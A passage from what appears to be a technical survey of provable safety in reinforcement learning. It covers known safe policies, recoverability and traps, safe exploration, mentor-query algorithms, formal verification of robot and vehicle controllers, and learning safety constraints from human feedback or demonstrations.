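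A company's current practice can fail to qualify as the known safe policy simply because of where the company sets the limit. Suppose a delivery firm has three minor collisions per thousand trips and adopts that rate as its limit. Its current practice then meets the constraint with zero margin, so the theorems do not apply. If the firm raises the limit to four per thousand, the margin $\xi$ is 0.001 per trip and $1/\xi^2$ is a million. If it lowers the limit because it wants the agent to be safer than its drivers, current practice violates the constraint.

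Software may also be unable to follow clinical practice. A doctor might reduce a dose because a patient looks confused, but the hospital's records contain only blood pressure and laboratory results. A program that copies the recorded doses would give the full dose to some confused patients. Because the program follows a different policy from the doctors, their good safety record does not apply to it.

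*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* considers the assumption realistic because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. This is plausible for a robot arm in a factory or a program that buys advertising. But an aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait, so its safe policy has to hold it level, respond to gusts and land before the fuel runs out. The designer therefore needs a working autopilot before learning starts. Doing nothing also fails when the constraint requires a service, such as keeping a hospital supplied with electricity.

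Engineers can also train a policy on recorded data. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that no algorithm that learns this way can ensure zero violation unless the Slater condition holds. To use the paper's method, engineers must also know a margin in advance. The recorded data have the same limits as an existing controller's records.

A policy from a simulator can have a smaller margin on the real machine. For the car, a simulator that is wrong by one part in 2,500 at each step can overstate the average time in lane by about 2 steps. A margin of 4 steps in the simulator then guarantees a margin of only 2 on the real car, which quadruples the bound on deployments.

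*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) requires a small model of whatever affects safety instead of a known safe policy. For a robot arm that can overheat, the model must track how often the motor has run, but not the objects the arm is sorting. The agent uses this model to check the expected cost of any policy before running it, and learns everything else from experience. The designer may merge two states in the model only if every action has the same cost in both and leads to the same distribution over the model's next states. If heavy objects make the motor hotter, a model that leaves out weight breaks this condition, and the agent can overheat the arm while the model predicts that it is safe.

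### Starting from an imperfect policy

Recent methods require less of the initial policy. MA-OPS can start from a policy that earns little reward and is only just safe, but it still needs a positive margin and a correct upper bound on the policy's cost. CV-OPS, an earlier algorithm that Zuo and Stradi describe, starts without any safe policy and finds one with at least half the best margin. While it searches, it can accumulate violations of order $1/\zeta^4$, which is 10,000 for $\zeta = 0.1$.

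In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent starts each episode with its own policy and switches to a prior policy at the last moment when it can still be sure of meeting the constraint. It judges this with a learned model, allowing for the model's uncertainty. Early in training, that uncertainty may make it switch even when its own policy is safe.

Switching to the prior policy in the middle of an episode requires more of it than running it from the start. The agent may switch in any state its own policy reaches, so the proof assumes that the prior's expected cost is no higher than an optimal safe policy's in every state. This is close to requiring that a safe action exist in every state. An autopilot with an excellent record in level flight may not meet the condition if the learner hands it an aircraft already in a spin.

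## Mistakes that can be undone, or a mentor who can be asked

An agent that starts without a safe policy will sometimes choose a harmful action. It can still learn if it can recover from the harm or ask someone before it acts. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes the agent can recover, often as a technical condition that gets little discussion.

### Resets and ergodicity

In the episodic setting, the environment resets after every $H$ steps to a state drawn from the same starting distribution, whatever the agent has done. If each step earns between 0 and 1 unit of reward, a mistake can lose at most $H$ units. A typical regret proof shows that the agent chooses a poor policy only while it is uncertain about that policy, and that each such episode yields data that reduce the uncertainty. This argument relies on resets both to limit the loss from a mistake and to return the agent to where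 it can use what it has learned.

For a machine that runs without resets, the usual condition is ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an environment ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other:

$$\text{for all } s, s' \text{ there is a policy } \pi \text{ with } \Pr(\text{the agent reaches } s' \mid s, \pi) = 1$$

Plaut and colleagues call such an environment communicating. If it has finitely many states, the quickest route between any two of them takes a finite number of steps on average. Let $D$ be the largest of these averages. An agent that enters a bad state by mistake can return to a good one in about $D$ steps, so it loses at most about $D$ units of reward. $D$ therefore plays the role that $H$ played in the episodic proof.

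If a car that acts ten times per second crashes and spends three days in a workshop, $D$ is at least 2.6 million steps, which makes the regret bound very loose but still finite. If the crash destroys the car, no policy can return it to its earlier states, so $D$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls such a state a trap. Once the agent has entered it, regret grows in proportion to time.

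The assumption can also enter through the definition of regret. Some papers compare the agent with a policy that starts from wherever the agent has ended up. By that measure, an agent in Hell has no regret from then on, because every action there is equally bad. Kosoy points out that algorithms built to do well by this measure in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

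### Why thorough explorers come to harm

Cohen and colleagues studied agents whose performance is guaranteed to converge to the best achievable from their current position, either outright (strong asymptotic optimality) or on average over time (weak asymptotic optimality), and proved that these agents would end up destroyed or incapacitated. The reason is easiest to see in an agent that uses Thompson sampling. This agent assigns a probability to each possible environment, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one.

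In the version of Heaven or Hell with a harmless "stay" action, suppose the agent gives Heaven a probability of 1%. Because "stay" reveals nothing about "go", that probability doesn't change until the agent plays "go". It does so the first time it draws Heaven, which has a 63% chance of happening within 100 draws and is almost certain within 1,000. If the agent is in fact in Hell, it can't undo that action.

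The general proof has the same structure. Cohen and colleagues treat an event as accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some computable policy would, with probability at least $\varepsilon$, cause the event within a fixed number of steps. An asymptotically optimal agent tries that policy infinitely often. The chance that the event has not happened after $n$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows.

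The ergodicity assumption rules out irreversible mistakes. Cohen and colleagues compare it with the common assumption that noise is Gaussian. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one that relies on every mistake being reversible can fail catastrophically when a mistake is not.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel restrict the agent to the part of the environment from which it can probably return, rather than assuming that the whole environment is ergodic. Their example is a beginner flying a radio-controlled helicopter, who at first keeps it low enough that it would land safely if switched off.

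Suppose somebody recalls the agent at a random time $T$. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ counts as safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\Pr\big(\text{following } \pi_r \text{ from } s_T \text{ leads back to } s_0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $s_0$ is the home state and $s_T$ is the state the agent has reached at time $T$ by following $\pi_o$. The probability covers both the randomness of the environment and the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in.

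The same return policy $\pi_r$ has to work across the environments the agent considers possible. For example, if a valley has two exits, one leading home and the other over a cliff, a way back certainly exists, but an agent that does not know which exit is which should not enter the valley.

Planning with average probabilities is also unsafe. Suppose a rover at the top of a crater assigns probability 0.8 to being able to climb out again. If the slope is too steep, every attempt will fail, so entering the crater carries a 20% risk of getting stuck. A planner that replaces the belief with its average treats each attempt as an independent 80% chance, so it predicts that the rover will eventually get out.

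Deciding whether any safe exploration policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter test that ordinary planning software can compute. They plan with the averaged model but subtract a penalty for every uncertain transition. For the crater, the penalty for one attempt is $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$, and the averaged model expects 1.25 attempts, so the method counts the risk as 40%. This cautious estimate is twice the true risk.

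They tested the method in a simulation of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using height data from a satellite. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. When the required probability of being able to return was 0.98, the rover reduced the entropy of its map, a measure of uncertainty, by 7,680 over 15,000 steps. When the required probability was 0.70, it reduced the entropy by 35,975. An unrestricted explorer reduced it by only 3,214, because it soon got stuck in a crater. The safety requirement improved exploration here, but requiring certainty of return would have made exploration impossible.

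To obtain these results, the designer has to supply a prior belief about the environment that lets the agent infer things about one place from observations of another. In the Mars simulation, the rover knows exactly which slopes it can climb and is unsure only about heights, which it can measure from a distance. If loose sand makes a 4-degree slope impassable, the belief is wrong everywhere, and the planned route home may not exist. The algorithm also takes the rover's current position as the new home whenever it replans, so the 98% applies to each plan, not to the whole mission.

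### Practising on similar actions

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, allow the transitions to be both unknown and random. They compare their method, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), to practising a tightrope walk a few feet above the ground before attempting it between two towers. The designer gives the agent a function $\alpha$ that matches the outcomes of one state-action pair to those of another, and a bound $\Delta$ on how much their probabilities differ:

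$$\sum_{s'} \big| P(s' \mid s,a) - P(\alpha(s') \mid \tilde s, \tilde a) \big| \;\le\; \Delta\big((s,a),(\tilde s,\tilde a)\big)$$

For the tightrope, $\alpha$ matches "wobbles on the low rope" to "wobbles on the high rope". The agent can then learn how often it wobbles without risking a fatal fall.

ASE keeps a set of state-action pairs that it has shown to be safe. It computes the policy that would earn the most reward under optimistic estimates, and follows that policy if it stays inside the safe set. Otherwise, it tries pairs inside the set that resemble the ones the policy requires, and adds a new pair once it can show that every possible outcome leaves a safe route back.

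The proof uses several assumptions:

- The agent starts with a set of safe pairs and can move freely among the states in it.
- It knows which actions are immediately dangerous, though not which ones lead to danger later.
- The agent can travel between any two states in a connected safe region within a bounded number of steps, with probability at least one half.
- Every outcome that can happen at all has a probability of at least $\tau$, and the agent knows $\tau$.
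- For every pair on the route back from a new safe action, the current safe set contains a similar pair, with $\Delta \le \tau/4$.

Together, the last two assumptions imply that if an outcome of the new action has a probability of at least $\tau$, its counterpart has a probability of at least $3\tau/4$, so the agent will see the counterpart if it practises enough. With $\tau = 0.01$, about 300 trials without an outcome rule it out at 95% confidence. But if a tyre bursts once in 10,000 trials, the agent has a 97% chance of seeing no burst in 300, and it will then treat bursts as impossible.

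If the assumptions are true, then with high probability ASE never takes a dangerous action, and all but a limited number of its steps are nearly as good as those of the best policy that can always return. For 100 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound on that number is about $3 \times 10^{15}$, even if the hidden constants are set to one and journeys within the safe set are short. Roderick and colleagues did not try to make this bound tight.

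In simulations, ASE was far more efficient, with less demanding settings than the theorem requires. The simulations were a grid of islands surrounded by danger and a platform game with sand, ice and concrete surfaces. ASE never reached an unsafe state in either, while three standard algorithms reached between 83 and 5,016 on average, even though they could use the same analogies.

In the platform game, two situations counted as similar only if the surface was the same. If the designer had left out the surface, the agent would have used what it learned about stopping on concrete to predict what happens on ice. It couldn't discover this error safely, because it would have to try stopping on ice.

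### Why asking occasionally is not enough

A mentor can supply knowledge that the designer could not write down. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* studies when this is enough. At each step $t$ the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either acts or asks the mentor, whose action $\pi^m(x_t)$ it then takes. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ of an action $y_t$ is the chance of getting through that step without catastrophe, so the chance of surviving all $T$ steps is the product of the payoffs. Regret is the gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's:

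$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Ordinary regret may keep growing in total as long as its average shrinks, but here the total must shrink to zero because even one catastrophe is too many. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice one can see whether an accident happened but not how probable it was.

To learn anything about situations in which it has not asked, the agent needs a link between them. The paper assumes local generalisation: taking the mentor's action for a similar situation $x'$ is almost as safe as taking the right action for $x$,

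$$\big| \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x')) \big| \;\le\; L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Even with this assumption, the worst-case expected regret in the general setting tends to 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly does not survive, although the mentor certainly does.

The proof represents situations as numbers between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the agent can't infer which is safe from what it learned in other sections. Suppose a million steps fall at random into about 32,000 sections, and the agent asks the mentor 1,000 times. It then has to guess in nearly all sections, and about half its guesses are wrong. With $L = 1$, each wrong action has on average about a 1 in 126,000 chance of causing a catastrophe,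 so the agent has only about a 2% chance of surviving half a million of them.

This works only if the number of sections is neither too large nor too small. With a million sections, each wrong action would be so close to harmless that the agent would survive at least 61% of the time. If there were fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask about every section.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

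The negative result depends on allowing the mentor's behaviour to be arbitrarily complicated. A positive result in the same paper covers mentors whose policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. It holds if the class has a finite VC dimension and the situations are "smooth", meaning that no small region can receive much more than its share of the probability. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class includes a policy for every possible assignment of two actions. For example, drivers who each brake whenever the gap falls below some fixed distance form a class with VC dimension 1. Smoothness is not needed if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, but that condition excludes even these simple drivers if gaps can take any value in a range.

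Under either condition, both the agent's regret and the fraction of steps on which it asks the mentor tend to zero. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm that predicts what the mentor would do. It asks the mentor when the current situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the predicted action.

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that it can, using three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

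1. They start with a learner that sees the mentor's action after every step. Their version asks at random on a fraction $k/T$ of the steps and learns only from those answers.
2. They add the rule about unfamiliar situations. The agent asks if no earlier question with the same predicted answer lies within a distance $\varepsilon$. A wrong prediction can then add at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk of catastrophe.
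3. They show that the resulting agent, without any change, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If its total extra risk is small, the states it visits follow nearly the same distribution as the mentor's, and even a disaster costs at most $T$ units of reward.

For a state with one variable and 100 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks the mentor about a million times and makes about 100 wrong predictions. The theorem uses $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, so with $L = 1$ the total extra risk is about $100 \times 0.0001$, or 1%. The regret is then about 1% of the highest possible reward.

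In general, the regret and the number of questions grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of state variables. This is slower than linear growth, but only slightly when $n$ is large. The table shows the fraction of steps on which the agent asks, again ignoring constant factors.

| State variables | After a million steps | Steps until it asks 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
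| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 6 (planar quadrotor) | 37% | $10^{28}$ |
| 11 (hopping robot) | 56% | $10^{48}$ |

The agent has to ask so many questions because it starts with no answers and must cover the whole space with them. Plaut and colleagues expect that recorded data from the mentor would greatly reduce the number. They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it maintains a large list of candidate policies that takes a lot of computation to produce.

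### Mentors for more general agents

Other results replace the distance measure with a prior over possible environments. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* starts with a countable list of world-models, whose predictions may depend on the entire history. It selects models from most to least probable until their total probability reaches $\beta$, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's value in that draw exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

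The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, provided that a program within certain limits on time and memory could recognise it. The designer does not have to describe the event. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true environment $\mu$. The proof imagines a second environment, $\mu_E$, that is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever after. The constant $c_E$ is the prior probability of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$. While $E$ has not happened, the data cannot tell the two apart, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent always keeps $\mu_E$ on its list. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks. In Heaven or Hell, it leaves "go" to the mentor.

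This gives much assurance only if the agent is extremely pessimistic. If the true environment has a prior probability of one in a million and $c_E$ is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be $10^{-11}$. A long period in which the mentor takes every action would raise the probability of the true environment and relax this requirement.

With probability one, the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and the probability that it asks the mentor tends to zero, but the theorems give no rate for either. They also assume that the lists contain the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that true rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Computing the agent's behavior is intractable except for very simple lists. Cohen and colleagues had earlier designed a related agent, Mentee, which asks when it expects to learn a lot from the answer. Mentee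 also performs at least as well as its mentor in the limit, and it outperformed both its mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents in a small environment with irreversible states.

Kosoy obtains finite bounds by assuming much more. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent has a list of $N$ hypotheses, one of which correctly describes both the environment and the advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and, in every state, must choose an optimal action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$. The agent acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis, but delegates the decision to the advisor if, under at least one remaining hypothesis, the advisor would never take the action the agent is about to take.

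This agent can end up much better than its advisor, who only has to act well occasionally. As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the average loss compared with the optimal policy shrinks as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. The bound is weak at realistic scales. With ten hypotheses, four actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and non-fatal errors that set the agent back about ten steps, it gives no guarantee unless the agent plans more than 300 million steps ahead, even with the hidden constant set to one.

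| Work | Environment | What the agent has at the start | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | MDP, infinitely many states | The mentor's policy class and a distance between states | The mentor | Regret and questions grow more slowly than $T$ |
| Kosoy | MDP, finitely many states | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | The optimal policy | Average loss tends to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1 |
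| *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* | Almost any | A prior that includes the truth | The mentor, from the agent's own position | Matches the mentor in the limit |

### When the mentor errs

A guarantee that an agent will do almost as well as its mentor doesn't make the agent safe if the mentor is unsafe. Suppose the mentor has a one in 100 million chance of a fatal error at each step. Over 100 million steps, the mentor survives with probability of about 37%, and an agent with almost no regret does about as badly. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

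The proofs by Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor always does the same thing in the same state. But a human driver may brake at a certain distance on one day and not on the next. No policy in the class then predicts the mentor perfectly, and the ordinary learning bounds that remain are too weak for the third reduction.

In Kosoy's algorithm, the agent treats an action as safe if every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking it. If those hypotheses all correctly include even a one in 10,000 chance that the advisor steers into the ditch, the agent treats steering into the ditch as safe. The pessimistic agent has a similar weakness, because its safety theorem covers only the first occurrence of an event. Once the mentor has run a red light, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same.

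### When the answer comes too late, or the agent does not ask

All these results assume that the mentor replies before the agent has to act. For the Mars rover that Moldovan and Abbeel consider, signals take 16.6 minutes, during which the rover could travel about 20 m at top speed, but it can stop and wait. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 40 m in the two seconds its backup driver needs to react, which is more than the 25 m it needs to stop on a dry road. The car would need either a model that predicts situations so that it can ask about them before reaching them, or a safe way to wait, which amounts to a safe policy known in advance.

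The agent also has to notice when it needs help. Plaut and colleagues require it to measure exactly how far the current state is from earlier ones, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has built such a detector. To a camera, black ice can look almost the same as a wet road. If the distance measure relies on the image, the agent finds a close match, predicts that the mentor would brake as usual, and doesn't ask. Local generalisation is false for this measure because two nearby states call for different actions. A measure that included road temperature might restore it, but the designers would have to know in advance that temperature mattered.

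### When the mentor does not recognise the danger

A mentor can help by vetoing dangerous actions or by demonstrating safe ones. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* warns that a supervisor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one they would never carry out themselves. For example, a doctor may approve an agent's unusual combination of drugs because she doesn't know that they interact dangerously. If the agent asks her to prescribe instead, she writes her usual prescription, which is safe whether or not she knows about the interaction. The agents in this section all ask for demonstrations, so they can benefit from safe habits that the mentor could not explain.

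Those habits may not help in states the mentor would never have reached. A backup driver who has always kept a safe distance may have no experience of a car that is already skidding. The regret in the 2024 paper does not penalize the agent for getting into such states, because it compares the agent with what the mentor would do in the situations the agent meets. The 2025 version adds that penalty by comparing the agent with a mentor who started from the same state and drove the whole way.

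Demonstrations also fail to prevent harm when the mentor's usual practice causes it. If a standard drug has a side effect that appears only years later, the doctor prescribes it with confidence, and an agent that asks her every time will prescribe it too.

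## A correct and observable definition of unsafe

Every theorem described so far protects only against what the designer has defined as unsafe. Papers often state the assumptions behind this definition in a line or two. Krasowski and colleagues, for example, take a set of safe states as given, and assume that the agent can observe the state fully and that the transition probabilities never change. For such a theorem to prevent accidents, the definition has to match the harm people want to avoid. The agent also has to find out which actions the definition forbids, and see enough of its surroundings to apply it.

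### A valid proof and a collision

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) used a theorem prover to verify several safety properties of robot controllers. One of them, passive safety, means that an obstacle can hit the robot only while the robot is standing still.

Suppose a forklift is moving at 4 m/s, its driver needs half a second to react, and it brakes at 2 m/s². It needs 2 + 4 = 6 m to stop. A robot drives into its path and stops 3 m in front of it. The forklift covers 2 m before the driver reacts, brakes over the last metre, and hits the robot at

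$$\sqrt{4^2 - 2 \times 2 \times 1} \approx 3.5 \text{ m/s}$$

The robot met its specification because it was stationary, and the proof contains no error. A shield's induction proof shows only that the robot stays inside $S_{\text{safe}}$, which here includes standing in front of a moving forklift. More training doesn't help, because the agent records no violation. If cutting across the forklift's path saves time, an agent rewarded for speed will even learn to do it. Engineers can discover the omission only from evidence outside the specification, such as accident reports.

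Mitsch and colleagues also verify a stricter property, passive friendly safety, under which the robot must leave others enough room to avoid a collision. The designer then needs to know how hard the forklift can brake and how slowly its driver might react.

### Legal and passive safety

Designers often deliberately exclude some collisions from their definition of unsafe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) considers a car in the middle of a busy motorway. The car cannot guarantee that others won't hit it, and a rule against being in that position would keep it parked. The paper proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical version of the legal duty of care, under which a car must never cause an accident. Krasowski and colleagues report that designers often weaken specifications in this way, to legal or passive safety.

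| Property | What the proof rules out | What it assumes about others |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | Collisions with stationary obstacles | Nothing |
| Passive safety | Collisions while the robot is moving | A top speed |
| Passive friendly safety | Also, stopping where others cannot avoid the robot | A top speed, a minimum braking power and a longest reaction time |
| Passive orientation safety | Collisions while moving, but only on the sides the robot is responsible for, such as the front | A top speed |
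| Legal safety | Accidents that the vehicle causes | Obedience to the traffic rules |

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* describes a shield for legal safety, meaning safety under any lawful behavior by other road users. In critical scenarios recorded in real traffic, the car executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner was unaware of other road users.

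The narrower specification makes driving possible because the shield has fewer outcomes to guard against. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes methods that predict where other vehicles could go but leave out behaviour for which the other driver would be solely responsible. A car using such a method can cross a junction on a green light without slowing for drivers who might run the red one. If a driver does run the red light, the real next state lies outside the model's predictions, and the resulting crash can injure the passengers without violating the specification.

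A car can also be legally safe and still be involved in many accidents. If it brakes sharply for every plastic bag, drivers following too closely may hit it from behind again and again. As long as the law blames those drivers, the theorem remains true no matter how many people are hurt.

Responsibility is harder to define than a collision. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) proves that a certain driving response is safe, but gives only an informal argument that the response satisfies the framework's principles of responsibility, because those principles have no formal definition.

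### Learning from yes-or-no labels

Some definitions are easier to apply than to write down. The owner of a cleaning robot can look at a picture and tell whether driving forward would take the robot over a cable, but could not express this as a function of the pixels. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) gives an algorithm, SABRE, that learns the definition from yes-or-no answers like the owner's. The agent asks its questions between episodes and may ask about any action in a state it has already visited, including actions it did not take.

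The designer supplies a class of candidate safety functions, each of which labels every action in every state as safe or unsafe. The agent discards candidates that contradict an answer, and treats an action as safe only if every remaining candidate labels it safe.

1. Fix the set of policies that every remaining candidate considers safe, together with one policy known to be safe in advance.
2. Create an artificial reward of 1 for each state in which the candidates disagree about some action, and 0 for all other states. Use an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, the "black box", to find a policy in the set that collects as much of this reward as possible.
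3. Run that policy for a batch of episodes, ask about the disputed actions in the states it visited, and discard the candidates that the answers rule out.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then return to step 1 with the larger set of safe policies.
5. After $H$ rounds, where $H$ is the length of an episode, use the black box to find the best safe policy for the real reward.

Suppose a robot is learning how close it may drive to a staircase, and moves 5 cm at a time. It knows that driving forward is safe at 50 cm from the edge and unsafe at 10 cm. It drives to 45 cm, stops and later asks whether driving forward from there would have been safe. If the answer is yes, it can reach 40 cm in the next round. Each round extends what the robot knows by at least one step, so $H$ rounds are enough for a whole episode. If the feedback were instead a number linear in distance, the robot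 could calculate the limit from two accurate measurements.

SABRE never takes an unsafe action. This holds with certainty, because the true safety function is always among the remaining candidates. The probability $\delta$ applies only to the other guarantees. With high probability, the final policy earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy, and the numbers of episodes and labels are at most

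$$\text{episodes: } \tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^4 d_\Pi d_\theta^2 d_{VC}}{\varepsilon} + H d_\Pi\, n_{\text{Alg}}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{H^2}\right)\right) \qquad \text{labels: } \tilde O\!\left(A H^2 d_\Pi d_\theta^2 d_{VC} \ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $A$ is the number of actions, $d_{VC}$ is the VC dimension of the candidate class, and $n_{\text{Alg}}$ is the number of episodes the black box needs for a given accuracy. The number $d_\Pi$ measures how many policies it takes to cover the states that safe policies can reach, and $d_\theta$ limits how widely candidates can disagree when they are all close to the truth. The theorem assumes both are finite.

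Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the first term in the bound on episodes by ten but only doubles the bound on labels. The slow growth in labels matters because people have to supply them. The number of episodes is a bigger obstacle. For 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a standard black box brings the total to about $4 \times 10^{18}$ episodes, with the remaining factors set to one.

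Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small synthetic problem with five-step episodes. The agent could learn about safety slowly on a path with high rewards or quickly on one with low rewards. Over 7,000 episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions, learned a near-optimal policy and queried only 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. PPO without safety constraints earned about as much reward but took many unsafe actions.

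### What SABRE assumes

The black box must be able to optimise any reward, including the artificial one, while running only approved policies. Engineers can enforce the restriction to approved policies by replacing every unapproved action with the known safe policy's action. Bennett and colleagues used PPO as the black box in their experiment, although it has no such optimisation guarantee. A poor black box lowers reward or slows learning, but it doesn't make the agent unsafe.

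Safety depends on the known safe policy and on whether the candidate class contains the true safety function. Bennett and colleagues call this dependence a major limitation. Suppose every candidate computes safety only from the distance to the stairs. After enough answers from dry floors, all the remaining candidates classify driving forward at 30 cm as safe. They give the same result on a wet floor, so the robot drives forward without asking and slides over the edge.

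The labels must also be correct. If the owner overlooks a cable and calls an action safe, the agent permanently discards the true safety function. The owner also has to judge an action's later consequences, because an action that does no immediate damage may leave the robot with no safe action at the next step. *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2024) notes that SABRE assumes a known safe action in every state. The paper's algorithm, LoBiSaRL, instead uses a statistical model of the labels to estimate safety pessimistically at every step until the end of the episode.

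*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) requires less from people, who only have to stop a run when it becomes unsafe. It uses these interruptions to build a warning system that flags a chosen fraction of future errors. If that fraction is 95%, one error in twenty still goes unflagged. The method also can't learn anything until some runs have become unsafe.

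### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

People can also show what is safe by doing it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the constraints that experts follow from recordings of their behaviour (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). If a driver could have saved time by cutting a corner but never did, a constraint may forbid it. This reasoning requires knowing what the driver was trying to achieve, and *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the usual assumption that the reward is known.

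*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids that assumption. It summarises each demonstrator's policy by the expected totals of certain features, and assumes that the unknown safety costs are linear in those features. Any mixture of safe policies is then safe too, because its expected cost is an average of theirs. The paper's method, CoCoRL, allows exactly the policies whose expected feature totals are averages of the demonstrators' totals.

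For example, suppose one safe driver averages 4 steps out of lane and 1 hard stop per trip, and another averages 0 steps out of lane and 3 hard stops. A policy that averages 2 of each is safe. CoCoRL rejects a policy with 0 steps out of lane and 1 hard stop, although it looks better than both drivers, because the data don't show whether hard stops are dangerous or prevent accidents. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no set of policies larger than the one CoCoRL accepts is guaranteed to be safe.

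This guarantee covers only expected totals and depends on accurate estimates of them. With 20 drivers, 5 features, 3 constraints and a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem requires about 18,000 recorded trips per driver to keep any excess cost below 0.1 with 95% confidence. As with SLUCB-QVI, the guarantee fails if the costs are not linear in the features.

A common alternative to learning constraints is to infer a reward that explains the expert's demonstrations and then optimise it without constraints. Lindner and colleagues prove that this can be unsafe. An optimal policy in a CMDP may have to randomise, but an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that does not. As a result, in some CMDPs every reward that explains the expert's behaviour also makes an unsafe policy optimal.

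Even with perfect demonstrations, the inferred constraint may not be the one the expert had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that an idealised form of constraint inference recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the failures themselves. An expert who avoids crashing must also avoid every state in which a crash is unavoidable, so the demonstrations would be the same under either constraint.

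This is convenient if the learner drives the same car, because the inferred constraint is then the border of the invariant set that a shield needs. It is dangerous if the learner's car has weaker brakes. If the expert's car brakes at 8 m/s², the learner infers that a gap of 26 m is acceptable at 20 m/s, but a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 33 m. Features that count collisions transfer better than features that measure following distance, because a safe following distance depends on the brakes.

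Practical methods often lose guarantees as well. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) replaces a difficult optimisation problem with an easier one, so its proof that the learned policy will match the expert's no longer applies.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

A shield approves actions according to the current state, but an agent often cannot tell which state it is in. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, give the example of switching on a light, which is safe unless there is a gas leak. A partially observable MDP is a model in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state, but not the state itself.

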